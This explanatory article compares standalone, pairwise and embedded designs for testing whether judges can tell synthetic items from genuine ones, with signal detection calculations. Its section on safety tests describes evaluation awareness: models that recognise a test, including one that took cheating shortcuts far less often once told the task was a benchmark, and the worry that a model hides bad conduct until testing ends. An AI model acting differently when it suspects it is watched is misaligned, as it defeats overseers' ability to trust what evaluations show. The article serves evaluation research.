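# Hiding One Synthetic Item Among Genuine Ones: How the Design Compares with Pairwise and Standalone Judgments in AI Evaluation

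## What does each design ask the judge to do?

An authenticity test measures how well a judge, either a person or a language model, can tell synthetic items from genuine ones. The synthetic item is the material under test, which an AI generated or an evaluator simulated. Genuine items come from people or from real-world use. In AI evaluation, researchers run these tests for two purposes. Some want to know whether generated text, pictures, speech or music passes as human work. Others work on safety tests, in which a developer places an AI model in an invented situation to see how it behaves, and want to know whether the situation passes as real use.

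To test whether a judge can tell synthetic items from genuine ones, evaluators can show the judge one item alone (a standalone judgment), a synthetic item beside a genuine one (a pairwise judgment), or a synthetic item among two or more genuine ones (an embedded design). The chance of guessing correctly falls as genuine items are added, so a judge who picks the synthetic item half of the time is performing at chance with two items but far above chance with five.

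### One review, shown three ways

Suppose a language model has written a review of an electric kettle, and an evaluator wants to know whether readers would think a customer wrote it.

In a standalone judgment, the judge reads the kettle review by itself and answers "real" or "fake". Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, ran such a test with 288 adults in the United Kingdom. They asked the participants to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and showed them 50 reviews of home and kitchen products one at a time, 25 from Amazon and 25 from OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The participants knew that they were looking for AI-written reviews but were not told how many there were, so they could label any number of them fake. To do well, a judge has to call the synthetic reviews fake and the genuine ones real. With equal numbers of each, guessing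 gets half of the answers right, and the participants got 50.8% right.

In a pairwise judgment, the judge sees the kettle review beside one that a customer wrote, knows that exactly one of the two is synthetic, and has to say which. Psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice, because the judge may not answer "both", "neither" or "I can't tell". The chance rate, the share of answers that would be correct by guessing, is 1/2. A judge who distrusts all online reviews will call any kettle review fake when it is shown alone. In a pair, the same judge distrusts both reviews equally and still has to find a difference between them.

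In an embedded design, the synthetic kettle review appears among, say, four genuine reviews. The genuine reviews are called fillers, and all five together are called an array. The judge's task depends on what the judge knows.

The judge may know that exactly one review is synthetic. With five reviews, the chance rate is 1/5, and with m items it is 1/m. The judge only has to pick the most suspicious review, without deciding whether it is suspicious enough to call synthetic. Arrays and pairs have different chance rates, so their scores need converting before anyone can compare them.

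Alternatively, the judge knows only that there may be a synthetic review. "None of them" becomes a sixth answer, and the evaluator has to include some target-absent arrays, which contain only genuine reviews, so that this answer is sometimes right. The judge must decide whether the array contains a synthetic review and, if so, which one it is. Memory researchers give participants the same task with previously seen items among new ones, and call it simultaneous detection and identification. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* describes the standard model, in which each item produces its own amount of evidence and the judge answers "present" if the largest amount passes a threshold. Let S be the probability that the synthetic review's evidence stays below the threshold, and G the same probability for a genuine review. If these amounts are independent, the judge answers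 "present" to an array containing a synthetic review with probability 1 − S × Gᵐ⁻¹.

Suppose a judge would find the kettle review suspicious 50% of the time and any given genuine review 10% of the time. With the array of five, this judge would report a synthetic review 67% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁴). Some of those reports would be correct only because a genuine review seemed suspicious, so the evaluator also asks which review is synthetic. If all five reviews were genuine, the judge would still report a synthetic one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

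Finally, the judge may not know that a test is under way. The judge reads the five reviews to choose a kettle, and the evaluator waits for an unprompted remark that one of them looks generated. The judge is not choosing from a list of answers, so there is no chance rate. A judge who says nothing may still have doubts. Covert tests therefore need their own rules.

In all these tasks, the judge does detection, which means deciding whether an item is synthetic. In a quality rating, the judge says how good, useful or natural an item is, and an item can score well even when judges can tell it is synthetic. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, tested computer speech both ways. On a 100-point quality scale, listeners gave the speech system XTTS an average of 76.6 and recordings of real speakers 74.8. When listeners heard single clips and had to label each one human or machine,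 they labelled XTTS human only 41.8% of the time, against 70.7% for the real speakers. The two tasks differ in the question the judge answers, not the form of the answer, so a judge who scores a review from 0 for "certainly fake" to 10 for "certainly real" is still doing detection, but also reporting a degree of confidence.

### What a detection rate means

A small study of presentation slides shows why a detection test needs genuine items even when the judge sees only one item at a time. In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SlideForge, an AI system that takes slides apart and rebuilds them in editable form. Eight participants looked at single slides and said whether a human or an AI had made each one. Nobody saw two versions of the same slide. The participants judged 77.4% of the slides from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to be AI-made, compared with 33.3%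 of those from a system named SlideCoder, 10.7% of those from SlideForge and 23.6% of the human-made slides.

Calling a synthetic item synthetic is a hit, and calling a genuine item synthetic is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of decisions under uncertainty, explains both as products of one process. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short primer. Applied to slides, the theory assumes that each slide gives the judge a weaker or stronger impression of artificiality. These impressions scatter around one average for genuine slides and another for synthetic slides. The criterion is the strength of impression the judge needs to call a slide synthetic. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far the synthetic average lies above the genuine average, in standard deviations. At zero the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart,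 and below zero the synthetic items look more genuine than the genuine ones.

Researchers estimate both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA. The formulas, as *Mistaking imagination for reality* gives them, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge with a high c is reluctant to call items synthetic.

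For the human-made slides, z(23.6%) is −0.72. For Claude Code's slides, z(77.4%) is 0.75, so d′ is 0.75 + 0.72, or about 1.5. For SlideForge's slides, z(10.7%) is −1.24, so d′ is −1.24 + 0.72, or about −0.5. The d′ for SlideCoder's slides is 0.3.

Nobody could interpret the detection rates without the human-made slides. If participants had also called 77.4% of the human-made slides AI-made, Claude Code's d′ would be zero, and its high rate would show only that participants tended to call slides AI-made. If they had called just 1% of the human-made slides AI-made, SlideForge's 10.7% would give a d′ of about 1.1, which would mean that slides that seemed nearly undetectable were fairly easy to spot. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the general point about studies of attention that a detection rate can fall because people see less well or because they have become more cautious, and that the rate alone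 is not enough to tell which.

The negative value for SlideForge is weak evidence of a real difference. Each participant judged between ten and twenty slides, for at most 160 judgments across four sources, and the gap between 10.7% and 23.6% could well be due to chance (p = 0.18). Zheng and colleagues conclude only that they have no evidence that SlideForge's slides are easier to detect than human ones. With so few judgments, this does not show that the two are equally hard to detect.

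Meng and colleagues' participants called 35.8% of the synthetic product reviews fake, and 34.2% of the genuine ones. By the same arithmetic, that gives a d′ of about 0.04 and a criterion of about 0.4, so they could hardly tell the difference and leaned towards "real" when in doubt. Meng and colleagues also gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models, and Grok-3 called every review real. An evaluator who had shown Grok-3 only synthetic reviews would have recorded a detection rate of zero and might have attributed it to the quality of the reviews rather than to Grok-3's bias towards "real".

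A pass rate of 100% is also the wrong target for a system that imitates people. In the speech study by Varadhan and colleagues, the commercial system PlayHT passed as human 71.5% of the time and real speakers passed 70.7% of the time, so PlayHT's d′ is about zero.

### When the synthetic item is a safety test

In safety testing, the synthetic item is usually a transcript of the messages, commands and results in a simulated session. The genuine items are transcripts from deployment, where the model works with real users. Evaluators want the two to look alike because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may act differently than it would with real users, which would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. In the worst case, it may hide bad conduct until testing ends.

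The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is recent and somewhat mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

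*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

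Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, applied all three designs to transcripts, with a language model as judge. In the standalone version, the judge rated a transcript from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes rated real programming sessions as tests with great confidence, which is the false-alarm problem again. In the pairwise version, they told the judge that one transcript came from a synthetic evaluation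 and the other from a real user, and asked it to rank the two by realism. They report the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakenly ranks the synthetic transcript as more realistic. A low rate means that the test is easy to recognise, and 50% means that the judge cannot tell the two apart. In the embedded version, which they call needle-in-a-haystack, they put one test transcript among several from deployment and asked the judge to find it.

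A judge with such instructions has a hint that the model inside the test never gets, so a second measure is somewhat useful. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports the realism win rate and also scans every transcript for unprompted remarks by the model under test that it suspects an evaluation. Menon, who examined the realism win rate in 2026, tried to bring the judge closer to the model's position by deleting the mention of a test from the judge's instructions, but the judge still knew that one of the two transcripts was synthetic.

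## How can scores from one, two and many items be compared?

A score of 50% corresponds to a d′ of zero in pairs, 0.84 in arrays of four and 1.47 in arrays of ten. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, calculated these values from a model of how the judge chooses. Any comparison between the designs needs such a model and depends on its accuracy.

The usual model is the equal-variance Gaussian model, which Landy sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*. It treats each impression of artificiality as a number. These numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0 for genuine items and d′ for synthetic ones. The model also assumes that the impression one item makes does not depend on the other items. It dates from the 1950s, and Green and Swets's textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) is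 a classic account of it.

### From sensitivity to accuracy

In the formulas, Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and φ(x) is the curve's height at x.

For a standalone judgment by an unbiased judge, with equal numbers of synthetic and genuine items:

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

The unbiased judge puts the criterion halfway between the two averages, d′/2 from each. The judge makes a mistake when random variation moves an item past the criterion.

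For a pair:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

In a pairwise judgment, the judge picks the item that gives the stronger impression, and is right when the synthetic item's number is higher than the genuine item's. The difference between the two numbers averages d′ and, because both vary, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Compared with a standalone judgment, the average is twice as far from the cutoff but the standard deviation is only 41% larger, so accuracy is higher even though the judge is no more sensitive.

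For an array of m items:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx, over all values of x

If the synthetic item makes an impression of strength 1, a genuine item falls below it 84% of the time. Three genuine items all fall below it 60% of the time (0.84³), and nine do so only 21% of the time. The integral repeats this calculation for every possible strength x, weights each result by how often the synthetic item makes an impression of that strength, and adds them up. With m = 2, it reduces to the formula for a pair.

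Accuracy under the model, for five levels of sensitivity, is as follows:

| d′ | One item | Two | Three | Four | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Each row describes one judge with one set of materials. At a d′ of 1, that judge gets 69% right with single items, 76% with pairs and 55% with arrays of four. These percentages differ only because each design converts d′ to percent correct differently, so they don't show that pairs help the judge or that arrays confuse them. To find out whether seeing genuine items helps, an evaluator has to compare d′ between designs.

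In Landy's worked example, a judge reports a signal in 47 of 60 trials that contain one and in 21 of 60 that do not, which gives a d′ of 1.17. Under the model, this judge would get about 80% right in pairs and about 60% right in arrays of four. An array score clearly below 60% would suggest that the longer task had made the judge less sensitive, or that one of the model's assumptions was wrong.

The realism win rate equals one minus the accuracy in pairs, so d′ = −√2 × z(win rate). A win rate of 24% corresponds to a d′ of 1, 36% to 0.5 and 64% to −0.5.

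Converting a score does not make it more precise. Hacker and Ratcliff published their table to replace one from 1964 that guaranteed accuracy only to within two percentage points. For a judge who was right 70% of the time with four items, an error of that size meant d′ could be anywhere from 1.42 to 1.57. Sampling error is usually larger. With 100 trials, a 70% score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, or about 0.17 in d′. Software now does the conversion under the same assumptions. The documentation of psyphy's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, a function for the statistics program R, specifies independent impressions and an unbiased observer.

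The column for one item holds only for a judge with a neutral criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two participants in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones. The other, who tends to say "old", recognises 98% and rejects 50%. Their overall accuracy is 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. For standalone judgments, evaluators should calculate d′ from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because the percentage of correct answers will understate the sensitivity of any judge who leans towards "real" or "fake".

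### How much does one trial reveal?

Designs also differ in how many trials they need. A trial is informative if accuracy changes steeply with d′ and if luck has little effect on the score. Statisticians combine the two in a quantity called Fisher information:

information per trial = (slope of accuracy)² / [p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the accuracy and the slope is how fast p rises with d′. After n trials, the standard error of d′ is about 1/√(n × information), so doubling the information halves the number of trials needed to reach the same standard error.

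The figures below are new calculations from the model, not experimental results. They apply when judges perform near chance (d′ close to zero), as they should when the synthetic item is convincing. They assume that trials are independent, that the judge has no position bias, and that standalone tests use equal numbers of synthetic and genuine items with a neutral criterion. Repeated verdicts from the same judge or about the same item would provide less information than independent ones.

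For a single item, the slope at chance is φ(0)/2, or 0.20. For a pair, it is φ(0)/√2, or 0.28. For an array, differentiating the integral at d′ = 0 gives ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx. The largest of m standard normal numbers has the density m φ(x) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹, so this slope is the expected value of the largest number divided by m. When m = 4, that expected value is 1.03, so the slope is 0.257 and the information is 0.257² / (0.25 × 0.75), or 0.35.

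| Items per trial | Information per trial | Information per item read | Trials for a standard error of 0.1 | Items read in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16 | 0.16 | 630 | 630 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.16 | 310 | 630 |
| Three | 0.36 | 0.12 | 280 | 840 |
| Four | 0.35 | 0.09 | 280 | 1,130 |
| Ten | 0.26 | 0.03 | 380 | 3,800 |

Large arrays are a poor choice when reading is expensive. Transcripts of programming sessions can be very long, and an evaluator may pay for human readers or a language model by the word. For the same amount of reading, single items provide as much information as pairs, and arrays of four provide about half as much. Arrays of ten take six times as much reading as pairs to reach the same precision.

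The designs differ less when synthetic items are scarce. Each pair or array uses one synthetic item, and a standalone test uses one for every two trials. The information per synthetic item is 0.32 for single items and for pairs, 0.36 for arrays of three, 0.35 for four and 0.26 for ten. Moving from pairs to arrays of three saves about a tenth of the synthetic items. Larger arrays save no more and use more genuine items, which may also be hard to get if they are private conversations.

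Even this small advantage disappears if the evaluator shows the same items separately. One synthetic item and three genuine ones yield 0.35 when shown as an array with a single choice. They yield more as four standalone judgments, because the judge gives four answers rather than one and each answer carries some information. The figure is 0.48 if the judge calls half of all items synthetic, and 0.40 if the judge calls a quarter of them synthetic.

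That comparison assumes that the judge keeps the same criterion, and Landy cites evidence that people do not. A shifting criterion adds random variation to every standalone verdict, whereas choosing from an array requires no criterion. If the criterion varies from one item to the next with a standard deviation of more than about 0.6 (on the scale where genuine items have a standard deviation of 1), the single choice among four becomes more informative than four neutral standalone verdicts. The statistical case for arrays is therefore strongest for judges who have no settled idea of what counts as suspicious.

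Arrays also do better when the synthetic items are easier to spot. At a d′ of 1, one trial yields about 0.15 with a single item, 0.26 with a pair, 0.36 with three items and a little over 0.4 with four or ten. At a d′ of 2, an array of ten still yields about 0.43, but a pair yields only 0.15 because the judge is right 92% of the time and most trials are too easy to be informative. *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)* similarly reports that a choice among four is slightly more powerful than a choice among three or two at a given d′. Single items still yield the most per item read at both levels.

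A large array is therefore useful for comparing generators whose output judges can already detect, because its scores can separate a fairly obvious fake from a very obvious one. It is much less useful for showing that a good generator's output is undetectable.

### What does a full ranking add?

A judge who picks one item from an array as synthetic has usually formed some opinion of the others. If only the pick is recorded, a judge who ranked the synthetic item second most likely to be synthetic out of four is marked wrong in the same way as one who thought it the most genuine.

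To keep that information, the evaluator can ask the judge to rank the whole array from most to least suspicious. The score for a trial is the share of genuine items ranked below the synthetic one. In an array of four, the score is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 when the synthetic item ranks first, second, third or fourth. The average over many trials estimates how often the judge would pick the synthetic item in a pair, so the formula for pairs converts this average to d′.

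This average is also the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier works. The curve shows how hits and false alarms both increase as a judge becomes more willing to call items synthetic. Landy proves, without assuming the Gaussian model, that this area equals pairwise accuracy. Evaluators can therefore compare an average rank with a pairwise score, provided that the judge assesses each item the same way in both tasks.

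The gain near chance is considerable. Under the assumptions of the previous calculation, the information in a ranking is the average of the squared expected values of the m ordered normal numbers:

| Items per trial | Single choice | Full ranking | Full ranking, per item read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Four | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Ten | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

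Ranking three items gives exactly as much information per item read as comparing a pair. Ranking four gives about 10% less per item than a pair, while choosing one item from the four gives 44% less. With ten items, a ranking gives three times as much information per trial as a single choice. The simple average score captures nearly all of the information in a ranking.

Three separate pairs would yield 0.95. The three comparisons within an array of four count for less because they all involve the same synthetic item. If that item is unusually convincing, it wins all three.

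A ranking is most fairly compared with a standalone rating on a fine scale, since both record degrees of suspicion. If the judge used the scale with perfect consistency, rating one synthetic and three genuine items separately would yield 0.75, compared with 0.57 from ranking them together. No real judge is that consistent, however, and a ranking doesn't require the judge to remember what "7 out of 10" meant an hour ago.

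People may also rank less carefully than is assumed in the model. *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests* compared three ways of testing whether people can tell two slightly different recipes apart. Repeated paired comparisons were the most sensitive and preference rankings the least. In a preference ranking, people order samples by how much they like them, and they can taste a difference without caring about it, so the result does not apply directly to ranking by suspicion. It is still a reason to run a small trial before relying on the calculated gain.

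### Is a forced choice free of bias?

Psychologists often recommend pairs as a way to remove bias. Wixted advises researchers who only want to measure performance to use them, since the participant just selects the item with the stronger signal and there is "no decision criterion to worry about." Percent correct is then adequate for telling which of two conditions is easier.

Forced choices avoid criterion bias, but a judge who must choose an item can favour a position instead. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes this position bias from the criterion bias that can affect judgments of single items.

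Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of perception, noticed in the nineteenth century that people's comparisons of two weights depended on which one they lifted first. Researchers now call this effect interval bias when the items come one after the other, but it also occurs when they appear side by side. Language models also have position biases.

In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories, then ran a new one in which observers did both a two-interval forced choice and two yes-or-no judgments in a row with the same timing. They found little evidence for the usual claims that the forced choice is unbiased and that it leaves sensitivity unchanged. In the new experiment, they also rejected the √2 advantage that the model predicts for pairs.

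For authenticity tests, that last result matters more than the bias. The table of accuracies is based on the assumption that d′ depends only on the judge and the materials, so it stays the same when the evaluator switches from single items to pairs. If human sensitivity changes with the task, a d′ of 0.5 from single items and 0.7 from pairs may not mean that having the genuine item for comparison helped the judge. However, the experiments Yeshurun and colleagues examined were perceptual, so judgments of whole reviews or transcripts may not depart from the model by the same amount.

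Putting the synthetic item first in half of the trials, as many evaluators do, cancels out position bias only when the judge cannot tell the items apart. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1 and a bias that gives the item in second position a bonus of one standard deviation. This judge is right 92% of the time when the synthetic item comes second and 50% of the time when it comes first. The average is 71%, which converts to a d′ of 0.79. If d′ were zero, the average would be 50% however strong the bias. Balancing the order therefore prevents position bias from making an insensitive judge look sensitive, but the bias still makes a sensitive judge look less sensitive than they are.

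The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the two orders separately:

d′ = [z(accuracy when first) + z(accuracy when second)] / √2

For the judge above, this gives (0 + 1.41)/1.41, which recovers the true value of 1.

The correction assumes that the bias adds a constant bonus to one position, which may be wrong. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) re-analysed published data and found that order effects were strong and common. It proposed instead that observers sometimes cannot decide and, because they have to answer, tend to guess the same position each time. Both models fit ordinary forced-choice data equally well but give different estimates of sensitivity, so an evaluator cannot tell from the answers alone which estimate to believe.

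The proposed remedy is to let judges say they are undecided. Fechner allowed this and counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong. Psychologists mostly dropped the option in the 1960s because, under signal detection theory, one item always makes the stronger impression. The option is worth having because judges will probably often be undecided when synthetic items are convincing. However, it brings back a kind of criterion, since judges differ in how readily they admit they are unsure.

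Bias can also change from trial to trial and average out to almost nothing. In the two-interval data reported in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, observers were right 48.8% of the time when the target was in the first interval and 50.9% when it was in the second. After correctly choosing the second interval, they were right 58.0% of the time if the next target was again in the second and 37.9% if it was in the first. After wrongly choosing the second interval, they were right 45.8% of the time if the next target was in the second and 54.1% if it was in the first. The data fit a habit of repeating a choice after it was right and switching after it was wrong. Such a habit adds noise to the score, and scoring each position separately will not reveal it.

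Observers have more positions to favour in an array than in a pair. In *Distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection tasks*, Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2014) note that some observers habitually select one location even when many are equally likely. They also note that when targets have recently been frequent at one location, observers can start choosing it more often within a few trials. An evaluator who uses arrays therefore has to spread the synthetic items evenly across all positions throughout the session.

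Adding genuine items does not protect the result from a careless judge, who lowers the measured d′ by about as much in arrays of four as in pairs. If a judge with a d′ of 1 picks the first item on a fifth of the trials without considering the others, the score falls from 76% to 71% in pairs and from 55% to 49% in arrays of four. Both reduced scores convert to a d′ of about 0.8.

Forced choice does not remove biases that come from the items rather than their positions. People who compare a vertical line with a horizontal line of equal length nearly always pick the vertical one as longer, whichever comes first. Similarly, a reader who believes that chatbots are wordy will pick the longer of two reviews as the synthetic one. That reader will score well above chance if the synthetic reviews are longer and well below chance if they are shorter. Evaluators have to address this bias when they choose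 the genuine items, because no formula can remove it afterwards.

### When the model breaks

The equal-variance assumption may fail for synthetic items in particular. A language model asked for a hundred kettle reviews might write a hundred similar ones, while customers' reviews range from two words to an essay. Or a generator might produce mostly excellent items and a few absurd ones, which would make the synthetic items more varied than the genuine ones.

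Suppose synthetic and genuine items seem equally artificial on average, but the synthetic ones vary one and a half times as much. In pairs, the judge is right exactly 50% of the time. In arrays of four, the judge picks the most suspicious item, and the greater variation makes this the synthetic one 31% of the time instead of 25%. The conversion table would give a d′ of about 0.2 for that accuracy. If the synthetic items vary only half as much as the genuine ones, accuracy in arrays of four falls to 17%, which converts to a d′ of about −0.3, while accuracy in pairs is still 50%.

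Standalone judgments can also mislead because d′ can depend on how readily a judge calls items synthetic. With the more varied synthetic items, a cautious judge who calls only 16% of genuine items synthetic will have a d′ of 0.33, while a suspicious judge who has identical impressions of the items but calls 84% of the genuine ones synthetic will have a d′ of −0.33.

A disagreement between an array score and a pairwise score is therefore weak evidence that extra genuine items changed the judge's sensitivity. The evaluator first has to rule out unequal variances. Confidence ratings help with this because the evaluator can use them to plot the ROC curve, check whether its shape fits equal variances, and report the area under it. Wixted also mentions dₐ, a version of d′ that allows for unequal variances, and refers readers to the textbook *Detection Theory* by Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman (2022).

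The formulas assume that a judge's impressions of different items are independent, but correlated impressions can help the judge. If the subject of two kettle reviews makes both seem a little artificial, that shared effect cancels when the judge compares them. If half of the variation in impressions were shared, a judge with a d′ of 1 would get 84% right in pairs rather than 76%. Well-matched genuine items could therefore make pairs and arrays more sensitive than the formulas predict.

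Memory has the opposite effect. A judge who reads or listens to items in sequence has to remember the early ones while taking in the later ones, but the model treats all m impressions as equally fresh. People generally compare two tones or two lines less accurately as the time between them grows.

Experiments on taste separated two possible causes. Tasters tried purified water and weak salt solutions in two-sample tests and in the triangle test, where they had to find the odd one out of three. Lengthening the delay between two samples lowered d′, which suggests that impressions fade. Interference, in which one sample disturbs the memory of another, also had a substantial effect. Both effects make a three-sample test harder, and the formulas don't account for them.

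Near chance, even a small loss of sensitivity would cancel the advantage of arrays over pairs. Information about d′ scales with the square of the judge's sensitivity. An array of four with a single choice yields 0.35 units of information, compared with 0.32 for a pair, so it no longer beats the pair if the longer task makes the judge 5% less sensitive. For an array of three, the break-even point is 6%. At a d′ of 1, the array of four stays ahead until the loss reaches about a fifth.

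The size of the loss depends on the material. A judge can see four faces at once and look back at any of them, but has to hear four voice clips one at a time. A judge who reads four long transcripts may remember little of the first after finishing the last.

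## Do people spot a synthetic item better when a genuine one is beside it?

People usually get more answers right when they can see or hear a genuine item beside the synthetic one. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, and comparing d′ instead of accuracy removes that part. The remaining benefit is substantial when the two items have a lot in common, as when two voices read the same sentence, but it is small and sometimes absent with two unrelated faces.

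### Two faces

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 80 photographs of real people and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 face generator. Some participants saw one face at a time and answered "real" or "not real". Others saw a real and a synthetic face side by side, matched for apparent gender and ethnicity, and picked the one that was not real. Gray and colleagues call the one-face task "forced-choice", a term psychologists usually reserve for the two-face task.

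The researchers recruited super-recognisers, who score far above average on face recognition tests, and two control groups of ordinary ability. One control group came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and the other from a university's volunteer database. Different people did each task, with 54 to 76 in each group.

The untrained Prolific controls called 31% of the synthetic faces "not real" when they saw them alone, and picked the synthetic face in 42% of pairs. Gray and colleagues describe accuracy in pairs as "somewhat higher". But 31% is a hit rate, which ignores how people did on the real faces, while 42% is the share of all answers that were correct. A fair comparison needs overall accuracy for single faces, which follows from the group's d′ of −0.489 and criterion of 0.342:

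z(H) = −0.489/2 − 0.342 = −0.59, so H is about 28%

z(FA) = 0.489/2 − 0.342 = −0.10, so FA is about 46%

accuracy = ½ × (28% + 54%) = 41%

The reconstructed hit rate is slightly lower than the measured 31% because d′ and the criterion are averages over participants. Putting the measured rate into the last line gives 42%. Either way, the apparent gain of 11 percentage points shrinks to one point or less. The other groups' results look like this:

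| Group | Hit rate, one face | Overall accuracy, one face (reconstructed) | Accuracy, pairs | d′, one face | d′, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific controls | 31% | 41% | 42% | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| Database controls | 30% | 41% | 42% | −0.47 | −0.31 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 50% | 54% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Prolific controls, trained | 51% | 49% | 48% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 64% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.58 |

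The d′ values are slightly more consistent with a real benefit. A judge with a d′ of −0.49 should do worse in pairs than with single faces, getting only 36% right, because a direct comparison strengthens the effect of a misleading impression. The controls did better than that. In all three untrained groups, d′ was about 0.16 higher in pairs. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but pooling them (a new calculation from the published averages and standard deviations) gives an increase of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.065, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

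Training removed the benefit of pairing. Trained participants spent about five minutes learning to notice flaws such as an odd hairline or a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and practised on single faces with feedback. Afterwards, both trained groups had a slightly lower d′ with pairs than with single faces, though the differences could be due to chance. Perhaps people who know which flaws to look for don't need a second face for comparison. Training also helped far more than pairing did, since the trained super-recognisers' d′ for single faces was 0.71 higher than the untrained group's.

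The untrained groups took between a third and two-thirds longer to judge a pair than a single face. But near chance, a pair yields about twice as much information about d′ as a single item, so pairs provided more information per second.

### Two recordings of one sentence

The gain was much larger for voices. Mai, Bray and colleagues (*Warning*, 2023) tested 529 people who were fluent in English or Mandarin. The genuine clips came from one female speaker in each language, and the synthetic ones from VITS, a speech generator trained on the same speakers. About half of the participants heard single clips and decided whether each was real or fake. The others heard the same sentence twice, once from the speaker and once from VITS, and chose the fake. Everyone could replay the clips as often as they liked.

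With single clips, the participants called 73.0% of the synthetic clips and 32.2% of the genuine ones fake, for an overall accuracy of 70% and a d′ of 1.07. With pairs, they were right 85.6% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.50. If d′ had stayed at 1.07, accuracy would still have risen to 78%, so the scoring accounts for about half of the increase and the comparison for the other half.

Pairs may help because both clips use the same sentence. Some sentences sound stilted whoever reads them, and a listener who hears one alone may take that as a sign that the voice is synthetic. In a pair, both clips share the awkwardness, so it cancels out. If about half of the variation in impressions came from features that both clips share, a listener with a d′ of 1.07 would get 86% right in pairs, which matches the result.

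An unsteady criterion would explain the result just as well. Suppose the true d′ was 1.50 in both tasks, but listeners' criterion for calling a single clip fake varied with a standard deviation of about 1. The measured d′ for single clips would then be about 1.07. In that case, hearing the clips in pairs spared listeners from having to decide how strange a fake must sound, but did not help them hear the difference better.

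Mai and colleagues consider their pairs unrealistic. A person who receives a suspicious phone call rarely has a genuine recording of the same words, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how often fraud would succeed. The lack of realism matters less to an evaluator who wants to know whether any difference is audible under the best conditions.

### A reference that the judge can trust

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested whether people spot a synthetic picture better when it appears beside photographs they know are real. In an ordinary pair, the judge doesn't know which item is genuine. They gave ChatGPT a photograph of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. A group of 115 participants saw one picture at a time, some real and some synthetic,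 and had a d′ of 0.10, which is no better than chance. Another group of 127 judged the same pictures, each shown between two photographs of the same celebrity, both labelled "real photograph", and had a d′ of 0.46.

Both groups judged a single picture, so their results can be compared without converting between designs. The references also lowered the criterion from 0.49 to 0.10, so people became more willing to call a picture synthetic. Kramer and colleagues estimate that recognition of synthetic pictures rose from 32% to 56%, while recognition of real ones fell from 70% to 62%. The score on synthetic pictures alone would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

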